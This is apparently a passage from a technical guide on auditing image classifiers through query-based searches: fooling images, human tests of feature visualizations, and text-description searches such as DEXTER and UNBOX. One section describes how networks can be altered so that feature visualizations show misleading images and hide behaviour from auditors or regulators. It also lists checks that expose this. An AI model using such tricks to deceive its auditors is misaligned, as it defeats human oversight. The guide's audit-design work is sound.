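The version that such an auditor can run mostly changes brightness and contrast, which audits are seldom about. The auditor could avoid this by measuring the distance in a network they own. Wang and Ponce similarly used a separate network to measure visual difference when they searched for images that produce equal responses in ResNet50. They used ResNet50's gradients for the search, but CMA-ES could replace them.

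The auditor could also choose a distance measure that fits what they suspect. To find out whether grass alone can sustain a "lawn mower" score, they could hold that score steady while lowering the output of their own mower detector. If the search ended in a picture of a lawn, they could check the finding with photographs of empty lawns. If it ended in a picture of a mower, the result would instead show that their detector had missed it.

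## When an image that maximizes the response misleads

An image can get a high "cup" score without looking like a cup to anyone. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved images using only a classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to a category. They had hoped for recognizable pictures, but people couldn't recognize most of the images, even when the classifier's confidence was close to 100%. Two years later, Nguyen and other colleagues added a trained generator to the search.

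### Near-certain labels for unrecognizable images

The search kept the best image so far for each category. At each step, it picked one of these images at random, altered it and queried the classifier with the result. If the altered image got a higher confidence for any category than that category's current best image, it replaced that image.

Nguyen and colleagues encoded the images in two ways. In the pixel encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and mutate independently. In the pattern encoding, a small network computes each pixel's color from its coordinates, so one mutation can change the whole image. For example, a bell-shaped function of the horizontal coordinate makes the image symmetrical, and a sine function of the vertical coordinate makes it repeat.

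| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (handwritten digits) | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (handwritten digits) | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Even the pixel search on AlexNet reached 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 categories, with images that look like static.

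The pattern encoding can produce better pictures. Visitors to a website called PicBreeder had used it to breed images by picking the ones they liked. Some of the results were recognizable objects, and AlexNet's label for them was often related to the name the breeder had given. The search on AlexNet could therefore have produced recognizable objects too, but nothing in the search favored them.

Confidence can also be high for an image that doesn't resemble the category, because it depends only on how the categories' raw scores compare. If "starfish" leads 999 equal rivals by 10 points, its probability is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 999), or about 96%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from training the classifier to learn how probable each category is given an image, but not how probable the image itself is. The images it would call a starfish can therefore include many that look nothing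 like its training photographs.

#### Real features in the patterns

Many of the regular patterns contained a feature of their category. The starfish image combined orange with the blue of water, the baseball image had red stitching on white, and the remote control image had a grid of buttons. Among the digits, images for "1" tended to have vertical bars. People would not guess the category from such an image, but once they know it, they can often see what the classifier may be responding to. The search only has to find features that distinguish a category from the others, and it isn't rewarded for adding the rest of the object.

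Many of the images contained a repeated pattern. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often fell slightly, so the repetition was not just an artifact of the encoding. They conclude that the classifier learned the parts and textures of objects more than their overall structure.

An auditor shouldn't discard an evolved image just because it is unrecognizable. The image might suggest that blue water raises the "starfish" score, which is the kind of unintended concept an audit looks for. Photographs of starfish on sand could test this.

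Several classifiers shared some of these features. When the researchers trained AlexNet twice from different random starting weights, the two copies gave the same label to about 64% of the images evolved for either one. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, agreed on only 17% to 21%. An auditor can likewise submit an evolved image to a few public classifiers. If they all give it the same label, its features are probably useful for the task in general. If only the audited model gives it that label, the image may point to something peculiar to that model or just exploit a flaw.

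### How later classifiers fare

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both searches on AlexNet and two later designs, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They also tried a simpler search, called SPOOF. It starts from a black image, sets one color value of a random pixel to a random number, and keeps the change only if the confidence rises. The table gives the median confidence across ImageNet's categories and the average number of queries per category.

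| Search | Queries | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 2,000 | 91% | 52% | 79% |
| Pixels | 8,000 | 26% | 29% | 95% |
| Patterns | 50,000 | 99% | 82% | 92% |
| Pixels | 50,000 | 99.9% | 80% | 99.5% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 97% | 98% | 99.6% |

With enough queries, the pixel search fooled AlexNet almost completely, so its weak result in 2014 came from too short a search, not from resistance in the classifier. The vision transformer was the easiest to fool with pixels. SPOOF changed only about 1% to 4% of the pixels, so its images are almost entirely black.

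These tests show that the problem isn't limited to early convolutional networks, but they don't show how the strongest vision models of 2026 would respond, since ViT-B/16 dates from 2020. The query counts are also larger than they look. The pattern search's 2,000 queries per category is an average from a run of two million queries, in which every image competed in all 1,000 categories.

A generator trained on real images doesn't rule out fooling images either. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) describes a search built like the later monkey experiments, with CMA-ES and part of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The search found images that fool CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text.

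Training a classifier on fooling images makes it harder to fool in some cases. Nguyen and colleagues trained a new ImageNet classifier with an extra category for these images, and new searches for fooling patterns then reached a median confidence of 12%, down from 88%. Repeating the process for 15 rounds made no difference for the digit classifier. Gupta and colleagues found little benefit in most cases, but they retrained only each classifier's last layer, which is a weaker defense.

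The retrained ImageNet classifier also put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder pictures in the "fooling" category, so it had partly learned to detect the encoding's style. If a provider trained its model to reject images from a well-known generator, this could mislead an auditor, because every search with that generator would end in low scores, whatever concepts the model had learned.

### Predicting a unit's response after seeing its images

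Even a recognizable image is of little use if it doesn't help people predict how the unit will respond to other images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people can make such predictions. Each unit was a feature map in Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet. Ten people saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and about half the time with no examples. They answered almost four seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

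A second experiment, with 23 people, gave the same ranking. Experts did no better than laypeople. With a single strongly activating example, accuracy was about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. With nine strong and nine weak examples, it rose to 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. Publications that show one synthetic image per unit therefore use the least informative of the formats tested.

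Photographs have an advantage in this task because the new images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply, fairly, that people want explanations of how a model treats ordinary inputs. Still, a participant can succeed by matching overall appearance. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, someone who thinks it responds to whole dogs will usually pick the right photograph. The new photographs also came from the extremes of the unit's response range, which made the choice as easy as possible.

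The same group then designed a task in which matching helps less, described in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a square covering a different place. One square was in the position that reduced the unit's activation most, and the other in the position that reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. The researchers recruited 323 crowdworkers and analyzed the answers of 50 for each type of example.

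| Examples shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, alone or in other forms | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

One of the "other forms" mixed photographs with synthetic images, and the other used photographs blurred everywhere except the patch that mattered most. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowdworkers. Ignoring the unit and always choosing the copy whose square covers the less varied area gave the right answer 63% of the time.

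This result counts against the idea that synthetic images isolate causes better than photographs do. But photographs didn't help much either, adding only about seven points of accuracy over guessing from the picture alone. The task may limit how much any example can help, since even blurring everything but the crucial patch, which nearly gives the answer away, didn't help more. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares' effects on the unit differed more, so some trials may have been hard because there was little difference to predict.

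Bigger models don't seem to solve the problem. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports extensive tests with people that found no improvement in interpretability from larger models, larger datasets, different architectures or different training methods. It examined individual units, so it leaves open whether combinations of units are easier to understand.

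### Networks altered to show the wrong image

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues present the strongest challenge in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They altered networks so that searching for a unit's preferred image produces a picture unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs.

In one demonstration, they started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They added a detector E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and combined the three:

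B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a large constant. For a photograph, E is 1, which makes B zero, so A equals F and responds to feathers. For a synthetic image, E is 0, which makes C zero, so A equals D and responds to donuts. A search that starts from noise never produces an image for which E is 1, so it ends with a donut. With such circuits on every output unit of Inception-V1, the researchers could rearrange all the maximizing images as they liked, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

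Their other method needs no detector. They added a component that has no effect until the activation exceeds anything that natural images produce. Synthetic images often push the activation well beyond that level, as with the goldfish unit, and the added component then controls the search. In one layer of a ResNet-50, the search produced nearly the same image for all 512 units, and the network's accuracy did not change.

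Geirhos and colleagues consider deliberate deception rare but possible, for example if a company wants to hide something from a regulator. Their searches used gradients, but the same trick could also work against a search that only queries the model if the detector recognized images from the auditor's generator.

#### Evidence from an unaltered network

To see whether something similar happens without tampering, they compared the activations that different images produce in each layer of an ordinary Inception-V1. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same category score 1 and photographs of different categories score 0. Synthetic images of a category scored close to 0 against photographs of that category through the first two thirds of the network, and the score rose only in the last third.

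They conclude that these images don't explain how the network processes natural ones. They reasonably allow for some difference in the early layers, where colors and fine textures matter. The low similarity in the middle layers, which respond to textures and parts of objects, is harder to dismiss. But the test covers only one method, from 2017, and the network can process an image differently from photographs even when the image contains a property that raises the score in photographs. Only altering photographs can show whether the image contains such a property.

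#### What a maximum can't guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from the two extremes of a function. Suppose someone knows which input gives the highest response, which gives the lowest, and both values. A safe guess for any other input is the midpoint, which is never wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

They show that no other way of using this information guarantees a smaller error when nothing more is known about the neural network. For every such network, another has the same two extremes but behaves differently enough in between to make the prediction wrong. No method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new input's response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

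The theorem is about the worst case. It rules out treating a maximizing image as proof, but it doesn't show that the image is uninformative. The people who saw synthetic images had no guarantee either, yet they were right 82% of the time about networks that had learned from photographs and had not been chosen to mislead them. An auditor also has thousands of lower scores from the search, although these don't guarantee anything about untested inputs.

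### The case for better images

Most of this evidence concerns the method that *Feature Visualization* described in 2017. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, argue that a better objective makes the images much easier to understand. They adjust an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference photographs, instead of maximizing a unit's activation. For a category score, the references are photographs of that category.

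In a test of the results, CLIP correctly classified 67% of VITAL's images of ResNet50 categories, compared with 13% of images from an earlier method called MACO and 69% of photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants also rated VITAL's images higher and described them in words closer to the correct label.

However, the method itself produces some of this success. An image that copies the statistics of goldfish photographs will probably look like a goldfish even if the classifier relies mainly on color, so its clarity is weak evidence about what the classifier has learned. The images can still suggest hypotheses. For the pineapple category, some of the most relevant inner units produced images of groups of fruit, and Görgün and colleagues suspect that the network had overfitted to training photographs that showed pineapples this way. Showing the network pictures of a single pineapple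 would test that.

#### Typical images instead of the maximum

Guancheng Zhou and colleagues take a different approach in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use a diffusion model to draw several images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

where p(x) is how probable the image x is among natural images, s(x) is the activation, and β sets how much the activation counts. Suppose images with an activation of 5 are 10,000 times as common as images with an activation of 10. With β = 1, the higher activation multiplies an image's weight by e⁵, or about 148, so the samples will still include about 67 images of the common kind for each of the rare kind. A search for the maximum would return only the rare kind.

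Zhou and colleagues also criticize the use of top-scoring photographs. A collection may contain few good examples, and when researchers show every image above a cutoff, many may barely exceed it. They can then infer a different meaning from a slightly different cutoff.

In a blinded test on 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that searches text prompts. The raters did not judge whether the concept was correct, and they did not rate photographs for comparison, so the result doesn't yet address the finding that photographs are better for prediction. The researchers acknowledge that their method may miss unnatural evidence that the model uses.

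*Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) applies a related idea to regions of the human brain. Because brain recordings are noisy, the method uses the measured activity as a soft constraint on an image prior instead of letting the activity determine the image directly.

#### A diagonal inside a diffusion model

In one recent case, synthetic images revealed something that dataset images had not made obvious. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, searched for what activates features inside Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes images by removing noise step by step. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a layer's activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is meant to represent one thing.

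For one feature, the search produced colored strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, at every stage of noise removal the researchers examined and from different random starts. The dataset images that activated the feature most shared no object or texture. The synthetic images helped the researchers notice that the compositions of these dataset images followed the same diagonal.

The synthetic image suggests a hypothesis, but the evidence for it is still only visual. The image also drove the feature to 10.6, whereas the feature's highest values in normal operation were 3 to 4. Mirroring the dataset images would be a simple test, because it reverses the diagonal but keeps every object, color and texture. If the hypothesis is right, the activation should fall.

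The search also depended heavily on its settings. It had to start from an image that the model produced with the feature turned up, because random noise led only to more noise. The researchers chose the other settings by eye. One change turned a feature's image from a muddy crowd into something like cables. Cables also appeared in that feature's dataset images, which supports the new interpretation. Without such a check, choosing the settings that give the clearest images would make features look easier to interpret than they are. When the researchers ran the search on ordinary channels of the layer instead of the autoencoder's features, one channel's response reached 14.3, far above its usual 3 to 5, but its image was a jumble of fur, eyes and paws.

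### Checks that would expose these failures

| What can mislead | Check | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier is confident about an unrecognizable image | Add the suspected property to photographs, or remove it, and compare the scores | Scores |
| The image is clear but doesn't help prediction | Have people use it to predict the scores of new photographs | Scores |
| The researcher chose settings that give clear images | Fix the settings, then test them on units not used to choose them | Scores |
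| Synthetic images take a different route through the network | Compare their activations with those of photographs, layer by layer | Activations |
| The network treats synthetic images differently on purpose | Have the generator redraw photographs and compare the scores | Scores |

For the prediction test, the auditor should give one group of people the evolved images, another the highest-scoring photographs found with the same number of queries, and a third no examples. The new photographs should include borderline cases as well as extreme ones. Each group needs to make about 90 independent predictions for a difference between 82% and 92% to be twice its standard error, and about 375 for a difference between 60% and 67%. All the groups can judge the same photographs, so adding people doesn't require more queries to the model.

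The last check in the table would expose the donut circuit. A photograph of a feather gets a high score from the altered unit, but if the generator redraws it, the detector classifies it as synthetic and the score drops sharply, even though people still see a feather. Ordinary loss of detail could also lower the score, so the auditor should blur the original photographs to a similar degree and compare their scores. Photographs of donuts would provide another test because they would barely activate the unit. High-scoring photographs would suggest that the unit responds to feathers, but Geirhos and colleagues note that a network's owner can also manipulate which natural images score highest.

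## Searching text descriptions to probe an image classifier

Almost every search so far has produced an image that someone then has to describe in words. An auditor can instead search over descriptions. A language model writes a description, a text-to-image generator draws it, and the classifier scores the image. The language model then rewrites the description to raise the score.

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, built a version of this search that needs the classifier's gradients. Its successor from 2026, UNBOX, needs only the probabilities that the classifier outputs, so an auditor could run it on a hosted model. Both look for the description p with the highest average score:

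s(p) = E_u[φ_j(G(p, u))]

Here G is the generator, u is the random noise it starts from, and φ_j is the probability the classifier assigns to category j. The generator produces a different image each time it is given the same description, so a description's score is noisy even if the classifier is deterministic.

### How UNBOX rewrites a description

The search starts from "a picture of a random object". The language model doesn't know the name of the target category and has to work towards it from the scores alone. Each round has six steps:

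1. The generator, FLUX.1-schnell, draws the current description once.
2. The classifier returns the probability of the target category.
3. The program compares this score with a moving average of earlier ones. A difference of more than 0.0001 counts as a rise or a fall, and anything smaller counts as no change.
4. The program sets the intensity of the next change. A score below 0.001 calls for a very different subject and setting, and higher scores call for smaller adjustments.
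5. A lookup table turns the trend and the intensity into a sentence of feedback. A language model called the feedback agent reads it and writes a critique of the description.
6. Another copy of the language model, the update agent, rewrites the description according to the critique.

Both agents run on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. They also see the last ten descriptions and their critiques, which helps them avoid returning to an idea that just failed.

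A longer memory holds every description that has scored at least 0.01. The program splits these descriptions into their meaningful words, has the generator draw each word by itself, and returns the five words whose pictures score highest as the result of the search.

#### The snorkel category, round by round

The descriptions and numbers in this table are illustrative, but they follow the published rules.

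| Round | Description | Score | Average of earlier scores | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A random object on a plain background | 0.00002 | – | Start exploring |
| 2 | A tropical fish on a plain background | 0.0004 | 0.00002 | Rising, but make large changes |
| 3 | A tropical fish over a reef in clear water | 0.006 | 0.0002 | Rising, make moderate changes |
| 4 | A sandy beach at sunset | 0.0003 | 0.002 | Falling, make large changes |
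| 5 | A swimmer over a reef in clear water | 0.21 | 0.002 | Rising, make small changes |
| 6 | A swimmer with a mask and breathing tube over a reef | 0.93 | 0.04 | Rising, make small changes |

After round 5, the program draws "swimmer", "reef" and "water" separately. If the pictures of a reef and of water score well without a swimmer, both words enter the list and stay there after the search finds the breathing tube. UNBOX can therefore report an unintended cue along with the intended object. In the real experiments, water, waves and marine animals often triggered ResNet50's "snorkel" category without any snorkel.

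The search is weakest in its first rounds. Two successive pictures unrelated to snorkels may both get probabilities far below 0.0001, in which case the feedback is "no change" even if the rewrite was sensible. Until a description happens to come close to the target, the search just tries whatever objects the language model suggests.

#### Cost

A search stops when the classifier has assigned ten pictures in a row to the target category, or after 1,000 rounds, which is about the number of images a monkey will look at in a short session. Testing single words takes extra queries, so a round whose description has five meaningful words can take six queries.

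Computing is the larger expense. A round takes about 15 seconds on two H100 processors, so a search that runs to the limit takes a little over four hours. Searching for all 1,000 ImageNet categories to the limit would take 174 days on the same equipment. DEXTER needs about ten minutes per category on three H100s.

### Why gradients help less than one might expect

DEXTER starts from a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a ... with ... and ...", and places a list of numbers in front of it. BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words, takes both as input and fills each blank with a word. Stable Diffusion draws the sentence, and the classifier scores the picture. DEXTER then works backwards through the classifier, Stable Diffusion and BERT to compute how small changes to the numbers would have changed the score. It adjusts the numbers accordingly, and BERT fills the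 blanks again.

The gradient was often too small to be useful after passing through all three networks. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a memory that records which word has had the best average score in each blank, and trained the list of numbers to make BERT choose that word again. For each of 30 categories, they generated 100 pictures from the final words and counted how many the classifier assigned to the target category. With several blanks, the memory raised that share from 12% to 75%.

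The memory needs only the classifier's scores, plus gradients through BERT, which the auditor owns. Much of DEXTER's success may therefore come from a part that works on a black box, although the experiment didn't include the memory on its own. UNBOX's results point the same way. On ten categories, its words had a similarity of 0.50 to the category's name without the long memory and 0.90 with it. (These ten must have been easy, since the average over 30 categories was much lower.)

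In one of DEXTER's recorded searches, for "patio", the best word so far went from "head" through "book", "man", "the", "republic", "tree", "window", "house", "courtyard" and "terrace" to "patio". The words before "window" look like chance, but from there on, each word names something closer to a patio. Scores can guide the search through these later words because pictures of houses and courtyards contain some of the features the classifier responds to.

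### Does the search find the right words?

UNBOX was tested on a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, using 30 ImageNet categories. Earlier work had found that the strongest features were incidental, such as a background, for 15 of these categories and belonged to the object for the other 15. Unlike UNBOX, the comparison methods CLIP-Dissect, WWW and DEXTER need the network's weights. CLIP-Dissect and WWW, which attach words to a network's inner units, also need a collection of photographs.

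The table gives two measures, and higher is better for both. One compares the words with the category's name, and the other with ImageNet photographs of the category.

| Method | Name, ResNet50 | Name, transformer | Photographs, ResNet50 | Photographs, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| WWW | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| DEXTER | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
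| UNBOX | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Random words | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

UNBOX did better than DEXTER on every measure with less access to the model, and on the transformer its words were the closest to the category names. It was well behind WWW on the photographs. Its lead over WWW in the first column is smaller than the standard deviation across its own runs, 0.09. Results were much the same on a third measure, similarity to keywords from captions of training photographs, where UNBOX scored 0.63 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for the transformer.

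The random words are too weak a baseline. UNBOX may draw and score 1,000 descriptions before it reports the best words, so the fair comparison is with the best words from 1,000 descriptions written without feedback. If each random description has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing the target object, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 shows it. A language model asked to name 1,000 varied objects might name many ImageNet categories.

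Similarity to the category's name is also an odd target for an audit, because the auditor of a labeled classifier already knows the name. The developers point out that low similarity may reflect a real bias in the classifier, as when "space bar" responds to any scene of somebody typing. That is true, but it means a low score can be explained away while a high one still counts as success. The examples are more informative than the averages. ResNet50 responded to outdoor sports in general for "baseball player", and the transformer responded to classrooms for "library" and to straight edges on unrelated objects for "horizontal bar".

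#### Birds on the wrong background

Two further tests used classifiers with a known weakness. Waterbirds is a set of pictures in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. A classifier trained on it tends to fail when a waterbird appears on land or a landbird on water. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, few of the blond people are men, and a hair-color classifier does badly on blond men.

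For these tests, the search started from "a picture of a bird" or "a picture of a celebrity". Whenever a generated picture got a high score, a vision-language model listed five details in it, and the program ranked the details by how often they occurred. The landbird list included "branch", and the waterbird list included "water". A separate network, CLIP, then compared these words with the training photographs to pick out birds on the wrong background, and the developers retrained the classifier to do well on its worst group. The table gives the accuracy on that group.

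| Source of the groups | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Correct group labels | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| B2T (captions of misclassified photographs) | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| LADDER (hypotheses from a language model and the data) | 92.4% | 89.2% |
| DEXTER | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| UNBOX | 88.6% | 90.0% |

UNBOX's words were as useful for retraining as the correct labels on CelebA, and nearly as useful on Waterbirds. This result is weaker than it looks for an auditor, because the words only had to be good enough for CLIP to tell land from water, and someone who had never queried the classifier might have guessed them. Retraining also requires the original photographs, which the auditor of a hosted model doesn't have.

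#### What people made of DEXTER's results

In the only test with people, a hundred crowdworkers compared DEXTER's pictures with the parts of real photographs that had excited the same inner unit. They did the same for DiffExplainer, an earlier method that also uses a diffusion model but adjusts a list of numbers that need not correspond to any words. Participants more often saw a similarity of meaning or context in DEXTER's pictures, and of shape, texture or color in DiffExplainer's. They also answered "none" less often for DEXTER. The differences were statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.032). This is what one would expect if searching with words favors things that have names over visual detail.

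The same people rated reports on two classifiers that tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One was trained on a balanced set of faces, the other on a set with mostly men in the younger group and mostly women in the older one. DEXTER generated 50 high-scoring pictures per group, and a language model captioned them and wrote a report on possible biases. The average ratings were between 3.9 and 4.2 out of 5, but the participants knew which classifier was biased and only had to judge whether each report was right about this. Giving them only the reports and asking which classifier each described would be a harder test.

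The reports are mixed. The one on the younger group, where men were overrepresented, listed gender last, after skin tone and idealized facial features, and called the emphasis on men slight. The one on the older group noted that most of the pictures showed women and that they looked young, but attributed this to society equating youth with attractiveness. A simpler explanation is that the classifier learned to treat "woman" as a sign of being in one's fifties, which would make pictures of young women score highly. Stable Diffusion's own tendencies could also explain the pictures. Reasoning about captions can't settle the matter, but scoring photographs of young women and older men would.

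### What changes when the code is a sentence

UNBOX runs the same kind of closed loop that Ponce and colleagues ran on monkeys, but their genetic algorithm changed images at random, whereas UNBOX uses a language model to guess which descriptions will score well. When "reef" raises the score, the language model will try "swimmer" long before "filing cabinet". This saves many queries if the classifier's associations resemble those in ordinary writing, but it keeps the search away from the answer if they don't.

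Steps in a text search also vary more in size. A small move in the code space of DeePSim, the generator used in the early monkey experiments, changes the picture slightly. Replacing one word of a description can change the whole picture, while adding an adjective may not change it at all. So it is hard to measure a smooth curve around the best description, as Wang and Ponce did around an evolved image.

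Generating only one picture per description makes the scores noisy. To test how repeatable Stable Diffusion's pictures were, Carnemolla and colleagues generated three sets of 100 from the same final description. For "volleyball", the classifier recognized about 55% of each set, so the average is stable, but the chance that it recognizes any single picture is close to even. UNBOX's five top-scoring words therefore need retesting, and generating 20 more pictures for each takes only 100 queries.

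#### Concepts the search misses

UNBOX reports a clear failure with the class "howler monkey". Many of ImageNet's howler monkeys sit in dense foliage, and the classifier appears to rely on subtle textures and shapes in the leaves. No rewrite of the description changed the score much, and the search did not converge. The paper says the method generally does poorly when a classifier relies on textures, fine color patterns or small fragments of shape.

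DeePSim would be a better choice for textures like these and for watermarks, because a language model may never propose "faint diagonal lines in the lower left corner", and a text-to-image generator may not draw them even if given that description.

Safety measures create another gap in what the search can find. DEXTER discards pictures that Stable Diffusion's filter flags as unsuitable. *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a similar project for text classifiers, had to add harmful sentences from an outside collection because its language model tended not to write them. The problem is worst for someone auditing a content-moderation model, because the concepts of interest are the ones that safety measures block.

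#### Concepts the search invents

An image generator adds details that the prompt doesn't mention. Suppose it usually draws a husky standing in snow, and a classifier's "dog sled" score depends only on snow. The word "husky" will then score well, even when UNBOX tests it alone, and the auditor will conclude that the classifier responds to huskies.

The results on CelebA are open to the same doubt. DEXTER's words for the "blond" category were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". If Stable Diffusion tends to give women fair hair, DEXTER would produce the same list for a classifier that used only hair. This classifier does treat men and women differently, but we know that from its errors on photographs of blond men. The same problem applies to "branch" and "water". A generator prompted for a bird will often add a branch, so "branch" could top the list even if it had no effect on the score.

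Carnemolla and colleagues argue that their results reflect the classifier and not the biases of BERT or Stable Diffusion. To support this, they started the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the category "tiger". The classifier still recognized 76.8% of the final pictures, compared with 75.4% after an ordinary start. This shows that the first word doesn't matter much, but it gives little evidence about the generator's influence, because the same generator drew the pictures in both cases.

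They also took the most prominent visual cue from each category's report and added it to the prompt "a picture of a ...", followed by the category's name. The share of recognized pictures rose from 65% to 81% on average. It rose for 20 categories, stayed at 100% for seven and fell for three. The one clear failure was "rifle", where adding "individuals in dark clothing" lowered the share by 17 points.

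However, the gains don't necessarily mean that the classifier relies on the cue. The classifier recognized none of the pictures of a "puck" without a cue and 79% with one. It may need an ice rink in the picture, but it is at least as likely that the generator drew the wrong kind of puck without the cue. A cue that makes the generator draw the right object will raise the score even if the classifier doesn't use the cue. Generating pictures that contain the cue but not the object would help to separate the two explanations.

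### Controls for a search in words

A different generator should redraw the images from the final descriptions, which takes far fewer queries than a second search. But most text-to-image generators were trained on captioned images from the web, so they are not fully independent of one another, just as DeePSim and BigGAN are not, and may well share a tendency to put huskies in snow.

If the classifier returns all its probabilities at once, unrelated categories provide a control without extra queries, since every picture made for "snorkel" also gets a score for "umbrella" and "library". If water in the picture raises dozens of these scores, it reveals little about "snorkel" in particular.

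The auditor should also compare the details in high-scoring pictures with those in low-scoring ones. If 60% of the high-scoring landbirds sit on a branch, but so do 58% of all the birds the generator drew, the branch only reflects how often the generator draws one.

Random descriptions need the same budget as the search. The language model can write 1,000 of them without seeing any scores, and the auditor then picks the best words by the same rule. A stricter control runs the whole procedure but gives the agents shuffled scores. Related work suggests this control could be revealing. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model improve prompts for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic by criticizing its own answers. When they deliberately gave it wrong answers to compare with, the final prompts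 did not do significantly worse. They think the critiques mostly improved the format and general approach, so it hardly mattered whether the feedback was right.

UNBOX has a different task, and shuffled scores would surely make it find "snorkel" less reliably. But in the bird experiment, a search that starts from "a picture of a bird" could easily come up with "water" and "branches" even if the scores it received were meaningless. An auditor who never ran that control would mistake those words for a discovery.

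The auditor still has to test the concept on photographs, in this case of snorkels out of the water and of water without snorkels. Searching text descriptions makes these tests easier to plan because the result is already a description of what to look for.

### What hosted models return in late 2026

UNBOX responds to changes of 0.0001 in a probability, but many hosted models no longer return output that precise. The large general-purpose models describe pictures in text, and the closest equivalent to a classifier's score is the probability the model gave to each token, or piece of a word, in its answer. An auditor can ask whether a picture shows a snorkel and use the probability of "yes" as the score.

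Google introduced these probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*), but the newer models no longer return them. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a fault, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the reply was that the 3.x models omit them by design. Users in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, describe the function failing from one day to the next, which would end an audit halfway through.

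OpenAI's models differ in whether they give token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't support them or let users set the randomness of its answers. Some older models still give probabilities under certain conditions. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got the 20 likeliest tokens from GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off. Another, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, wanted to use the probabilities to measure confidence in class labels, but they came back empty whenever the answer had to follow a fixed format.

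Some narrower services still return numerical scores. In June, OpenAI added moderation scores to its main interfaces, so an auditor can at least study the moderation model this way. OpenAI's Decisions API, generally available since October, returns typed answers to as many as 400 questions per request about text and images. This makes it easy to ask about many concepts in one picture, though the auditor should check that the answers don't depend on the other questions in the request.

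| What the service returns | How an auditor can score a description |
|---|---|
| A probability for every category | Use the target's probability, as UNBOX does |
| Only the top few categories, or rounded values | Use the probability once it appears, and start with a broad sweep of descriptions |
| Token probabilities | Ask a yes-or-no question and use the probability of "yes" |
| A label | Draw many pictures and count how many get the label |
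| Text | Draw many pictures, ask the same question about each, and count the answers |

Counting labels takes many queries. With 20 pictures per description and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points, and testing 1,000 descriptions takes 20,000 queries. Counting also doesn't help at the start of a search. Pictures with a 1% and a 5% probability of "snorkel" will both get some other label, so the auditor can't tell which is closer.

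Du and colleagues deal with this problem for text classifiers that return only a label. They first have a language model write sentences around words from a large dictionary, then sort the sentences by label. To derive a number from the labels, they make increasingly large random changes to a sentence and record how large the changes can get before fewer than 70% of the altered versions keep the label. They then represent each label with sentences that tolerate large changes and resemble others with the same label. An auditor of an image classifier could do the same with altered descriptions or pictures.

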